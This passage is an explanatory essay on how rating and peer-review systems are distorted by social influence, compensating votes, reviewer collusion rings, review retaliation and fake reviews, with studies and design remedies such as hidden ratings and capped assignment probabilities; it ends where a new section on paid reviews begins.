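On a website, researchers can plant a vote at random and see how people react, which the sports studies can't do. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this for five months on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments, they gave some a false up-vote, some a false down-vote, and the rest nothing. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups came from the planted vote and not from the quality of the comments.

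A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Readers did not correct the false up-votes, since these comments attracted no more down-votes than untouched ones, according to the paper as quoted in *Meta*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. False down-votes drew some further down-votes, but they also drew extra up-votes, which the researchers called a "correction effect", according to MIT News. One of the researchers, Taylor, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers corrected the false down-vote while others followed it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final rating.

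If half the voters compensate for a displayed score and half follow it, their responses can cancel out to an average of zero, and the voters will seem honest. An organiser testing their own site therefore has to count up-votes and down-votes separately.

The extra up-votes may not all have been deliberate corrections. Muchnik and colleagues found that the planted votes also made more people vote, on a site where people mostly vote up anyway. Suppose a comment's readers would normally cast five up-votes and one down-vote, for a net score of 4. If a false down-vote catches their attention and twice as many of them vote, in the same proportions, they cast ten up-votes and two down-votes. The score rises to 8, or 7 with the false vote included, even though nobody was trying to correct it. Taylor says that the proportion of up-votes also changed, and that the planted votes did not seem to attract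 a different kind of voter, so increased attention does not fully explain the extra up-votes. Still, the experiment did not record why readers voted as they did.

On Reddit, a much larger site of the same type, readers did not make up for false down-votes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) planted random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, waited four days, and subtracted their own vote from the result. A false up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average. A false down-vote lowered a post's final score by 5% and a comment's by 37%. A few very popular items dominate such averages, but the down-voted groups still scored significantly lower after they removed the top 1%.

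The difference is most likely due to the layout of the two sites. Reddit puts high-scoring comments first and by default shows only the top 200, while the site in the earlier experiment did not sort comments by popularity. An unfair down-vote on Reddit pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can vote it back up. I expect correction to fail on any site that hides low-ranked items.

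### Scientists who see other reviewers' scores

Expert reviewers might be more willing than casual readers to push back against other people's scores. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested this in *Social Influence among Experts*, using a real competition for small research grants run with Harvard Medical School. Reviewers from seven US medical schools gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The researchers then showed 247 of them an invented range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers. The range was always entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. The reviewers could then revise their scores. A control group saw only their own scores again.

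Reviewers who saw other scores revised their own 47% of the time, while nobody in the control group changed a score. A reviewer who wanted to rescue a proposal from low scores could have raised a 6 to an 8, but every revision except one moved toward the other scores, usually by one point. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore conclude that reviewers did not try to counterbalance the others.

This is good evidence against compensation in that setting, although the reviewers had little reason to compensate. Everything was anonymous, the prizes were $1,000 or less, and the reviewers had no particular reason to suspect each other of bias. A sensible person who learns that several experts disagree with them may honestly change their mind. Reviewers who had given an 8 also couldn't have compensated, since they always saw lower scores and had no room to go up. But reviewers in the middle of the scale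 could move either way, and they too moved toward the group about half the time.

Reviewers lowered very good initial scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time, so showing reviewers each other's scores may hurt a bold proposal that some love and others hate. The awards depended only on the initial scores. The researchers calculated that only two of the six winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had been used.

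### Voting toward a deserved total

Some people say openly that they compensate. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the site shows the net total, called karma. In a discussion under *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user describes voting according to how much karma a comment should display. If two comments by newcomers both deserve about 10, but one has 10 and the other 18, this user might strongly down-vote the second and leave the first alone. Another says they are far more likely to down-vote a mediocre comment when its karma is high, and don't bother to up-vote things that others have already up-voted. On the EA Forum, a related site about effective altruism, one user describes up-voting good-faith comments when others have been too harsh, even if the comments contain significant errors.

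These accounts come from a handful of people who enjoy discussing voting rules, so we can't use them to estimate how common the habit is. They do show that it exists, and they include the motive, which the experimenters had to guess. These users saw the total as a message from the whole community to the writer, and they wanted to make that message right rather than to win anything.

The discussion began with a proposal to make down-votes count double or triple against the writer's overall karma. The first user pointed out that one of the two newcomers would then gain about 9 points and the other would lose between 7 and 15, even though the voter considered their comments equally good. The voter down-voted because 18 points was too many, but the new rule would have treated the vote as a judgment that the comment was bad.

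Another user objected to the whole practice, arguing that a vote should express what the voter thinks of the comment because that is the best way to find out what the community thinks. The user argued that compensating gives each voter more power but makes the collective estimate worse. The user also noticed that when voters compensate, the order in which they read a comment could change its final karma, as it did for the three voters who ended at 0.8 or 0.5.

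The reply was that honest votes produce a misleading total too, because popular threads have more readers. Suppose one comment has 1,000 readers and another has 100, and a tenth of the readers of each vote it up. The totals are 100 and 10, though readers liked the two equally well. If everyone stops voting once a comment has what it deserves, say 20, the totals will be 20 and 10. This persuaded the objector that compensation might convey more information than voting blind. I find the argument convincing for totals but not for averages, which don't grow with the number of readers. A site could also correct the problem by dividing the votes by the number of readers, which would leave people free to vote honestly.

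### When compensation repairs a result

The case for compensation is strongest when one vote is dishonest and one person offsets it. Suppose five judges think a performance is worth a 7, but one of them is the performer's friend and gives it a 10, raising the average to 7.6. If another judge realises this and gives a 4, the average returns to 7.

Compensating can go wrong even if the colleague is right about the friend. If two judges compensate by giving a 4, the average is 6.4, which is as far below the honest score as the friend's vote had raised it above. If all four do it, the average is 5.2. They could share the correction by taking off three quarters of a point each, but judges who score at the same moment can't see whether the others are doing so. Judges who vote in turn and see the running total can avoid correcting twice, but they may start following each other.

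The colleague may also be wrong. If the friend honestly thought the performance deserved a 10, the panel's average opinion was 7.6, and the compensating 4 cancelled a sincere dissent. The same thing happens on a larger scale in LeGrand and Cytron's equilibrium. Suppose nine raters think a product is worth 0.9 out of 1, and a tenth gives it a 0. The honest average is 0.81. If everyone compensates, the nine vote 1, the tenth votes 0, and the average is 0.9, as though the tenth rater had never voted. That result is fine if the tenth rater works for a competitor, but terrible if he is the only one who noticed that the product can catch fire.

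Compensation also gives extra weight to whoever does it. The rater in the example at the start of this section, who voted 1, moved the average by 0.7 points, while her honest opinion would have moved it by 0.1. In effect she voted seven times, and her only justification was her own belief that the others were wrong.

A correction is therefore most likely to help when the bias is well documented, its size is roughly known, and a single person is responsible for making the adjustment. An organiser fits these conditions better than a rater does. The organiser can leave out the friend's score, or subtract an estimate of the bias from it. Subtraction is difficult because, as Braeunig notes, national bias varies between judges and between cases, and judges may change their behaviour once they know about the adjustment. But at least the organiser makes the correction once and keeps a record of it.

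### What to show raters, and when

The simplest way to discourage compensation is to hide the running total until a person has voted. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison of two websites by Wu and Huberman. Ratings followed regular patterns on the site that hid earlier ratings until people had voted, while opinions on the site that showed them tended to end up either neutral or polarised. But hiding totals deprives readers of a guide to what is worth their time, and it conceals little if the site still sorts by them, since anyone can see which items are at the top. Shuffling the items would fix that. In a study by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger also describe, random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of dull material.

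Another drawback of hiding the total is that nobody can correct a false vote they can't see. People may still compensate for votes they expect. Ski-jumping judges don't need to see a colleague's score to guess that it will favour a compatriot.

A compromise is to hide the average until, for example, 50 people have voted. On a scale from 1 to 10, the tenth voter can swing the average by up to 0.9 points by choosing one end of the scale over the other, while the fifty-first can swing it by less than 0.18. Late voters can still compensate, but each has less effect. However, early readers get no guidance, and a small panel may never reach the threshold.

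For panels, it makes more sense to ask everyone for a score before showing them anyone else's, as the Harvard competition did. The organiser then has an honest first opinion to compare with any revision. This takes reviewers longer, and the organiser has to decide which score counts. The first score leaves out what reviewers learn from each other, including that a proposal has a fatal flaw, while the revised score gives more weight to people who don't change their minds. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to revise their scores, and that the most highly cited reviewers revised less often than the rest. Some reviewers may also exaggerate their first scores to influence the group if they know others will see them. I would normally use the first scores to decide and let reviewers change them only with a written reason, such as an error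 they had missed.

A forum can also change what a vote means. One LessWrong user suggested letting readers state the total they think a comment should have. The site would count an up-vote if the comment was below that figure and a down-vote if it was above. This makes compensation open and automatic, and with many voters the total settles near the middle of what they asked for. Another user objected that it is hard to name the right number on a scale with no top or bottom. Showing up-votes and down-votes separately would be simpler and would give voters less reason to manage the total. A member of the site's team had tried this and found seeing the down-votes unpleasant.

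Whatever the display, the organiser should record what each voter saw: the total, the number of votes, the item's position on the page and the time. Without this record, nobody can later work out whether a 1 was a response to an 8.0. The record alone isn't enough, because items with high totals are usually better and so attract high votes from honest people too. The organiser should therefore also hide the total from a random tenth of voters. If people who see an average of 8.0 give the same items lower scores than people who don't see it, some of them are compensating. If they give more 1s and more 10s but the average is unchanged, some are probably compensating and others following.

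The log reduces raters' privacy because it ties each person to each vote, and raters who fear that a contestant might see it may become too kind. Figure skating officials responded to pressure on judges by concealing who gave which score, but this made biased judging harder for outsiders to detect. An organiser can keep the names in a separate file that few people can read, though raters then have to trust whoever holds it.

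## Finding and limiting collusion among reviewers

Two reviewers who trust each other can arrange favourable reviews of their own papers, which neither could do alone. Scientific conferences try to prevent this by hiding authors' names from reviewers and deciding who reviews what. Colluding authors get round both safeguards by telling each other the titles of their submissions, hiding from the organisers that they know each other, and asking to review each other's papers. They then recommend acceptance.

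The computer scientist Michael Littman drew attention to such groups, known as collusion rings, in 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, he wrote about them after three 2019 conferences found evidence of the practice, and many more scholars then told him what they had seen. In Littman's account, some colluders also used duplicate accounts, privately lobbied senior reviewers and sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring. He withheld the details of the case, and other public accounts are also vague, so outsiders cannot say how common rings are.

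People have reason to manipulate the choice of reviewer because it strongly affects the evaluation. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that evaluations depend primarily on who the reviewers are and what they know.

### How a bid becomes a review

Large conferences let reviewers "bid" on papers, which means saying how much they would like to review each one. A computer combines the bids with a measure of expertise to give every reviewer–paper pair a similarity score. It then picks the assignment with the highest total score, while giving each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, use a formula modelled on that of a large AI conference:

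similarity = (1 + A) × 2^B

A is 1 if the paper is in one of the reviewer's specialities, 0.5 if it is in a neighbouring one, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 for an eager bid, 0 for an indifferent one and −1 for an unwilling one. An eager specialist therefore scores 4, an indifferent specialist 2 and an unwilling specialist 1. The bid can change the score by a factor of four, compared with at most two for expertise.

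Real conferences also rely heavily on bids. At AAAI 2021, another large AI conference, 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organisers estimated that about four fifths of those matches might not have happened without the bid. Bidding helps honest reviewers get papers they want to read, but it also lets a dishonest reviewer come close to choosing a friend's paper.

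### A mock conference with known colluders

Researchers can rarely prove which bids at a real conference were dishonest, so Jecmen and colleagues collected bids in an experiment where they told some participants to collude. They asked students in a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University to bid on 28 invented paper titles. Each student had a set of specialities and was the supposed author of one paper. Thirty-five students bid honestly. In a second round, 31 bid as colluders, most of them in groups of two to four, and tried to be assigned each other's papers to review. The researchers warned them that the organisers were looking for suspicious bids.

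Simple methods worked best. Eleven students bid eagerly on their friends' papers, added a few eager bids on other papers as cover, and were indifferent to most of the rest in their field. Nine did much the same but said they were unwilling to review most of the other papers in their field. The researchers mixed each group of colluders with honest bidders and ran the assignment, and everyone who had used either method received at least one friend's paper. This is a modest measure of success, since each paper had three reviewers and the other two might have been hostile. Three students tried a cleverer method, agreeing with their friends to bid on the same cover papers so that there would not be room for all of them there, but they seldom succeeded.

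Jecmen and colleagues then tried three simple detection programs, each of which ranked the 28 reviewers from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would place the colluders halfway down the list on average. The best program, which counted unwilling bids and subtracted eager ones, placed them about a quarter of the way down, or around seventh. An organiser using that list would have to investigate several honest people for each colluder. The other two programs, which looked for pairs bidding on each other's papers and for unusual combinations of bids, did essentially no better than chance.

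The counting program was also much better at catching students who had bid "unwilling" on most other papers. Those bids had gained the students nothing, so a colluder who knew about the program could omit them and still get the friend's paper.

### Favouritism without an agreement

Littman told Times Higher Education that people had alleged similar corruption in the review of grants for US funding agencies. But favouritism on a grant panel doesn't require a ring. Suppose a panel member once supervised an applicant and gives the application a 2, on a scale where 1 is best, while the other members give it a 3. The supervisor may have promised a good score, or may simply like the applicant. But the supervisor could give the same score because they know from experience that the applicant finishes difficult projects, or because they sincerely admire the approach, having both learned it in the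 same laboratory.

Better statistics can't fully solve this. Boudreau points out that people with shared training can honestly reach similar judgements, and that an author's training, institution and professional contacts are too closely connected for researchers to vary one alone. Agencies may also recruit panel members from strong departments. Applicants from those departments would then be more likely both to know a panel member and to deserve funding.

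An agency could measure the advantage of having a contact on the panel by sending applications at random to one of two equivalent panels. Suppose that 20% of applicants with no contact on either panel win grants, while applicants with a contact on one panel win 30% of the time when they get that panel and 24% when they get the other. The contact's presence raises their success rate by six percentage points, and the other four points of the ten-point gap come from other differences between the applicants. But the six points could reflect a deal, a friendship or useful knowledge.

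A deal between reviewers can be distinguished from innocent explanations such as admiration only because it depends on getting something in return. If Ana scores Ben more generously when he is in a position to repay her, admiration alone doesn't explain her scores. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025), in *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You*, looked for this pattern at an online retailer where colleagues' ratings affect pay and careers. Employees nominated people to rate them, and supervisors could veto a nomination or add raters. The average employee received 4.87 ratings, including 2.27 from people the employee was also rating.

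Artz and colleagues found that these mutual ratings were about 0.2 points higher than one-sided ones on a scale from 1 to 5, or a quarter of a standard deviation, after adjusting for the person's other ratings and the rater's general leniency. This alone does not show a trade, because friends may choose each other as raters. But supervisors sometimes vetoed one half of a planned exchange, so that one employee rated a colleague who would not be rating them. These ratings were higher than other one-sided ratings but lower than those in completed exchanges. Liking or a good working relationship would explain the part of the difference that remained after a veto, and the prospect of a good rating in return would explain the rest.

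The comparison is imperfect because supervisors did not choose their vetoes at random. They were less likely to veto a rater who worked closely with the employee, so the vetoed pairs may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The premium was also much larger when both employees were ready for promotion but did not compete with each other, because they worked in different departments and at different ranks, which fits a trade well. The premium was larger, too, for pairs who rated each other in both of the periods studied, but lasting friendships would have the same effect.

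None of this requires an explicit agreement. Employees knew who had rated them but did not see the individual ratings, so a cautious employee might have given generous ratings.

### Raters who avoid giving offence

Wikipedia members vote publicly on which of them should become administrators. A member who hopes to be a candidate therefore has to consider how their votes will look to the people who may later vote on them. In *Peer Evaluations*, Klapper, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) studied these votes and interviewed members. They argue that future candidates want to seem engaged and demanding without making enemies.

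*Individuals less likely to evaluate peers negatively if facing evaluation themselves* (2024), a summary by Dahlander's business school, ESMT Berlin, reports that members about to face evaluation voted more often than others, but tended not to vote when doing so might offend someone or decide the result. They aimed their negative votes at inactive members, who were unlikely to retaliate, and at candidates whose result was already obvious. The researchers found no sign that they used positive votes to win favor with active members. The tactic seems to have worked, since these members were more likely to receive positive evaluations and be promoted.

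The total can mislead even if every vote cast in this way is sincere. Suppose 70 members favour a candidate and 30 do not, but half of the critics don't vote. Recorded support is then 82% instead of 70%. A check for false votes would not detect this, because the distortion comes from the 15 missing votes. Conferences reduce the problem by requiring assigned reviewers to give an opinion, though a nervous reviewer can still soften it.

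### Why anonymity did not clean up figure skating

If raters fear retaliation or expect favours, the obvious remedy is to hide who gave which score. The International Skating Union did this after the 2002 Olympics. A French judge there had said at first that her national federation pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a Russian vote for a French couple. The union reasoned that secret scores should make such deals pointless, because a judge could break one without anyone finding out.

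*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) compared skaters' scores at events with and without a compatriot on the panel, before and after the judges became anonymous. The advantage of having a compatriot was about 20% larger after the change. The increase was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that anonymity made favoritism worse, but there was no sign of the reduction that anonymity was meant to produce. The average panel had also grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted one compatriot's influence. Skaters' advantage at events in their home country also rose sharply.

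Zitzewitz suggests that keeping judges' scores anonymous may weaken outside scrutiny as well as vote-trading deals. Before the reform, only 25–30% of a compatriot judge's effect on a skater's average score came from that judge's own score. The rest came from higher scores by the other judges, possibly through the vote trading that Zitzewitz described in 2006. Once the scores were anonymous, nobody could separate the two parts, so trading may have declined while judges favoured their own compatriots more. Some trading continued, though. Under the later scoring system, skaters still did slightly better when a compatriot was judging another discipline at the same event.

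The reform also left the choice of judges to the national federations, which had tended to pick those with the strongest records of national bias. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and favoured the least biased. Hiding the scores would do little to stop a loyal judge from keeping a bargain, because such a judge needs no supervision.

Conferences use a different kind of anonymity. They hide reviewers' names from authors to protect reviewers from retaliation, but the organisers know who wrote each review and can look for patterns that suggest dishonesty. This doesn't stop friends from telling each other what they are reviewing, and the protection ends if the names leak.

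### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use to manage reviewing, let people look up the authors, reviewers and area chairs (senior reviewers who recommend a decision) of supposedly anonymous papers. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, learned of the bug on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then somebody had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's total. The next morning the organisers found that a commenter had publicly named the reviewers of 600 papers.

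The leak soon led to attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. ICLR also found outsiders harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. ICLR had reports that people might have known about the bug since 11 November, so any score changed during the discussion between authors and reviewers was suspect.

ICLR froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. It also restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state. The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided the workload would be unreasonable. The reset was possible only because the original scores still existed, which is another reason to keep first scores. However, it also erased honest changes of mind by reviewers whose objections the authors had answered, and the new chairs had to read the discussion and guess where it would have led.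 The reset also could not undo deals made before the discussion, since the original scores would already reflect them.

In a retrospective, ICLR (2026) reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances looked similar to that of earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole but provides little evidence about individual papers, since fifty corrupt acceptances would be less than 1% of the 5,355 papers ICLR accepted. The organisers banned the members of the ICLR community they found to have colluded or made threats, and rejected their submissions, but did not say how many members this involved. Many of the cases involved people from outside that community.

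The damage from the leak depended largely on timing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, reports in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that the leak had a very minor effect on its own papers because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews. Organisers who lock scores early leave less time for anyone to pressure reviewers.

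### Conflict rules and limits on bidding

The easiest way for organisers to limit collusion is to avoid assigning reviewers papers by people they know. NeurIPS (2026), the handbook of one of the largest AI conferences, tells participants to declare relatives, close friends, doctoral advisers and students, and anyone with whom they have published original research in the last three years. It also bars reviewers from papers by anyone with whom they have shared an institution in that period. Software can check publications and employers, but not friendships, which colluders will not declare.

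Authors can also misuse the rules by declaring conflicts that don't exist. Suppose the organiser chooses three reviewers at random from ten qualified people, one of whom is the author's friend. The friend has a 30% chance of getting the paper. If the author falsely declares a conflict with five of the others, the chance rises to 60%. The *Peer-review Ethics* of ICML, another large AI conference, therefore treats unsubstantiated conflicts as interference with peer review.

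Organisers can also make bids less powerful. In 2021 and 2022, AAAI required every reviewer to make a minimum number of positive bids, so that nobody could ask for a single paper and refuse the rest. But a colluder can meet the quota by bidding on papers from other fields. Under the formula above, an eager bid outside the reviewer's specialities scores 2, while the friend's paper scores 4, so the colluder is still more likely to be assigned the friend's paper. The organiser could instead let an eager bid raise the score by a fifth rather than double it. This would weaken the colluder, but honest reviewers would get fewer of the papers they want, and a ring of real specialists would still score well on each other's papers.

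AAAI also required each paper's reviewers to come from different parts of the world. This makes it harder for a local collusion ring to supply all three reviewers, but one member can still be assigned to another member's paper.

### A cap on the chance of any match

The organiser can prevent any match from being certain, however a colluder bids. Jecmen and colleagues describe their earlier proposal to cap the probability that any reviewer receives any particular paper. An algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within this cap, then draws the assignment at random. AAAI used this method for part of its 2022 assignment.

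Suppose each paper needs three reviewers and the cap on any reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper is one half. At least six people must then have a chance at the three places, since 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. A friend who could previously count on getting the paper now has at most an even chance. If a friendly review raises the paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 45%, the expected benefit of bidding for it falls from 20 percentage points to at most 10. If the draws are independent, two friends who bid for each other's papers will both get them at most a quarter of the time.

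A cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper is weaker against a larger ring. If four friends bid for the same paper and each has a 50% chance of getting it, two of its three reviewers will be friends on average. With independent draws, the chance of at least one friend would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Lowering the cap to 25% would reduce the average to one friend and the chance of at least one to 68%. Duplicate accounts also weaken the cap, because each account gets its own chance, so the organiser has to verify identities first.

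A cap reduces the expertise of the reviewers assigned to a paper. Suppose twelve people are available for a paper, with similarity scores of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Without a cap, the paper gets the three reviewers with the highest scores, which total 11.

| Cap | People sharing three places | Expected total score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | none |
| One half | 6 | 9 | 18% |
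| One quarter | 12 | 6.5 | 41% |

With a cap of one quarter, on average one reviewer in three has a score of 1, meaning that the reviewer is either a specialist who doesn't want the paper or an outsider who is indifferent to it. That is a lot to give up for protection against a ring that may not exist. If twelve eager specialists were available, the cap would not reduce similarity at all, so it suits large fields much better than small ones. The organiser can try several caps on the real bids before the draw, measure how much similarity is lost under each, and use a looser cap for papers with few qualified reviewers.

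The draw also provides evidence that an ordinary assignment can't, because chance decides which of a paper's bidders review it. If papers score much higher when a particular group of bidders wins the draw, the organiser knows that those bidders affect the outcome, but not that they are colluding, since they may simply admire that kind of work.

### Screening for reciprocal pairs

An organiser can also search for pairs of reviewers who bid eagerly on each other's papers, but some honest pairs will do this by coincidence. If each of n reviewers has written one paper and bids eagerly on k papers at random, the chance that a given pair bid on each other's is about (k/n)². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of innocent matches is roughly

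n²/2 × (k/n)² = k²/2

If each reviewer makes five eager bids, about 12 pairs will bid on each other's papers by chance, however large the conference is. Those pairs could include most of the 28 reviewers in the mock conference, which helps to explain why the search failed there, but they would be a small fraction of 5,000 reviewers. When Jecmen and colleagues simulated a conference of that size, the search worked extremely well against rings whose members all bid on each other's papers. However, the researchers had programmed those colluders to bid that way, and some of the real students had deliberately stayed indifferent to a friend's paper to avoid looking too connected.

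Honest reviewers do not bid at random either. If the 5,000 reviewers belong to 50 fields of 100 people and bid only within their own field, each field produces about 12 innocent pairs, or about 620 in all. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is far from proof of collusion.

A simpler approach is to prevent any two people from reviewing each other's papers, as AAAI did in 2021. This avoids accusing anyone, and a large conference can usually find another reviewer. A workplace may lose more useful information this way, because close colleagues often know each other's work best. Artz and colleagues found that employees were more likely to decline to rate others after a supervisor had vetoed one of their mutual nominations.

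A ring can respond by forming a longer cycle, in which Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ana's. In the mock conference, four students used cycles with high success, and in the larger simulation the search for pairs missed them. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) shows that an assignment without any short cycles always exists in some realistic settings, and gives a fast method that finds very good assignments of this kind in practice. But if Ben repays Ana at a different conference next year, neither conference's assignment contains a cycle. To detect that, conferences would have to pool their records, and the pooled records would be a tempting target for another leak.

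### What the 2026 penalties can do

Several conferences now also rely on severe punishment. NeurIPS removes colluders from its reviewing system, rejects all their papers, and informs their institutions and other conferences. The chairs of ICML 2026 went further, warning in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) that collusion on one paper may lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about it.

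This deters some people much more than others. Suppose again that a friendly review raises one paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 45%. An author with only that paper gains on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 44%, because (1 − 0.44) × 0.45 is about 0.25. An author with nine other papers, each with a 25% chance, expects 2.5 acceptances when honest and 2.7 when colluding, so a risk of about 7% of losing them all cancels the gain. Bans and disgrace also deter both authors, but the rule mainly gives senior researchers a reason to watch their co-authors.

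A mistaken accusation therefore does more damage, and organisers have little time to check. NeurIPS lets the accused respond, but its chairs' decision is final because the schedule is short. Suspicious bids justify quietly reassigning a paper to another reviewer, but before rejecting ten papers an organiser should have direct evidence, such as messages between the colluders or a duplicate account.

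## Keeping retaliation and bought ratings out of online reviews

Online shops and booking sites have less control over their raters than a conference does. Almost anyone can open an account, nobody assigns the reviews, and a seller often knows which customer complained. Sellers have retaliated against critical buyers with bad ratings, paid for praise, and posted fake complaints about competitors. Large groups of people with no commercial interest can also lower a product's score within days.

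### Retaliation on eBay

eBay used to ask buyer and seller to rate each other after every sale as positive, neutral or negative. It published each rating at once, so whoever rated second could respond to the other's rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides were dissatisfied, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with a negative one, but about three days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had rated them positively.

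These exchanges made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides rated, but the threat of retaliation affected many more transactions. In one American sample, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were less than positive. Yet Bolton and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 21% of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied. That estimate depends on assumptions about what buyers who left no rating thought, but even a much lower figure would mean that many unhappy buyers kept quiet.

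eBay considered two remedies. It could hide both ratings until each side had rated or a deadline had passed. Or it could keep the open ratings and let the buyer add a second, more detailed one that the seller could not trace. Bolton and colleagues tried both on 192 students in a laboratory market. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's good, and the seller, once sure of the price, chose what quality to deliver. Under the old rules the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The extra buyer rating raised that by 27%. Hiding both ratings raised it by 16%, a difference that could easily be chance.

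Hiding the ratings also made people less willing to give them. Sellers rated 34% of their buyers instead of about 60%, probably because seeing a positive rating had encouraged them to give one in return. The extra buyer rating hardly changed how often people rated.

eBay chose the extra rating in spring 2007. Buyers could now score the seller from 1 to 5 on the description, communication, delivery time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after ten ratings. When a buyer gave a negative open rating, the seller retaliated 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed scores behind a positive open rating, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time. Buyers chose for themselves which to do, so this wasn't an experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason for a hundredfold gap.

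About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed scores still left a positive open rating, so the old score continued to make bad sellers look better than they were. The design also suits a market where the buyer pays first and the seller faces little risk, but someone who lends their flat to a stranger needs to know about the stranger too.

### Revealing both reviews at once

Airbnb, where people rent out their homes, tested the other remedy in May and June 2014. In the control group, a review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the treatment group, it stayed hidden until both host and guest had submitted reviews. If only one of them did, the review appeared two weeks after checkout, according to Mantica's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

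*Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings when they could not see the host's review first. Reviews containing negative text became 12% more common among guests and 17% more common among hosts. Guests had evidently been using some one-star ratings to retaliate, and both sides had been holding back milder criticism. The average rating hid these changes because they pulled it in opposite directions. Guests' average fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that the share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%.

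Unlike the students in the eBay experiment, Airbnb's users wrote more reviews under the new system. They had to submit their own review to read the other person's, and the time between the first review and the second fell by 35%. This may explain why hiding the ratings worked better on Airbnb. RentACoder made the same change in 2005. Its freelance programmers received less feedback afterwards, although the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21.

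Fradkin and colleagues did not find that more honest reviews steered guests away from bad hosts. A difference of a hundredth of a star is probably too small for a traveller to notice. Airbnb nevertheless extended the system to the whole site in July 2014 and has kept it.

Hiding reviews until both sides have written does not help with people who never write. In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had gone many days without reviewing, whether their review was good or bad. Review rates rose by 70%, and the five-star rate fell by eight percentage points. The missing reviews had been less favourable, as with the silent critics on Wikipedia, but paying for them is expensive. Hiding reviews also lets a host who expects a bad one delay it for the full two weeks by writing nothing, and a dishonest host can take more bookings in the meantime.

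### The hotel next door

A site can try to keep out fake customers by accepting reviews only from people who have paid. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, measured what happens without that rule by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Planting a fake review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

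The two sites can't be compared directly because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, giving the average hotel 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore asked whether the gap in bad reviews between the sites was wider for hotels that somebody nearby had a reason to attack. Suppose hotels with a close neighbour get 27% bad reviews on TripAdvisor and 16% on Expedia, while isolated hotels get 24% and 15%. The gaps are 11 and 9 points, so the estimate of sabotage by neighbours is two points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes TripAdvisor's general harshness and any real difference in quality that both sets of guests would notice.

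They applied this to 2,931 hotels in midsize and large American cities, counting one- and two-star reviews as bad and hotels within half a kilometre of each other as close. They also expected small owners to cheat more, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but if the owner gets caught, the scandal affects all the owner's hotels. For example, TripAdvisor had once removed reviews from several hotels in an Irish group after an executive at one of them solicited praise.

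The results fit the prediction. A typical hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them bad. A hotel near an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more bad reviews than an isolated hotel. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

The evidence that hotels sabotage their neighbors is stronger than the evidence that they inflate their own ratings. TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any cheating. It is much harder to explain why the ownership of the hotel next door would make honest guests dislike a hotel more on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. But these figures only measure differences between kinds of hotel, so the method would miss fake reviews if every hotel planted the same number.

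### Paying customers to be customers

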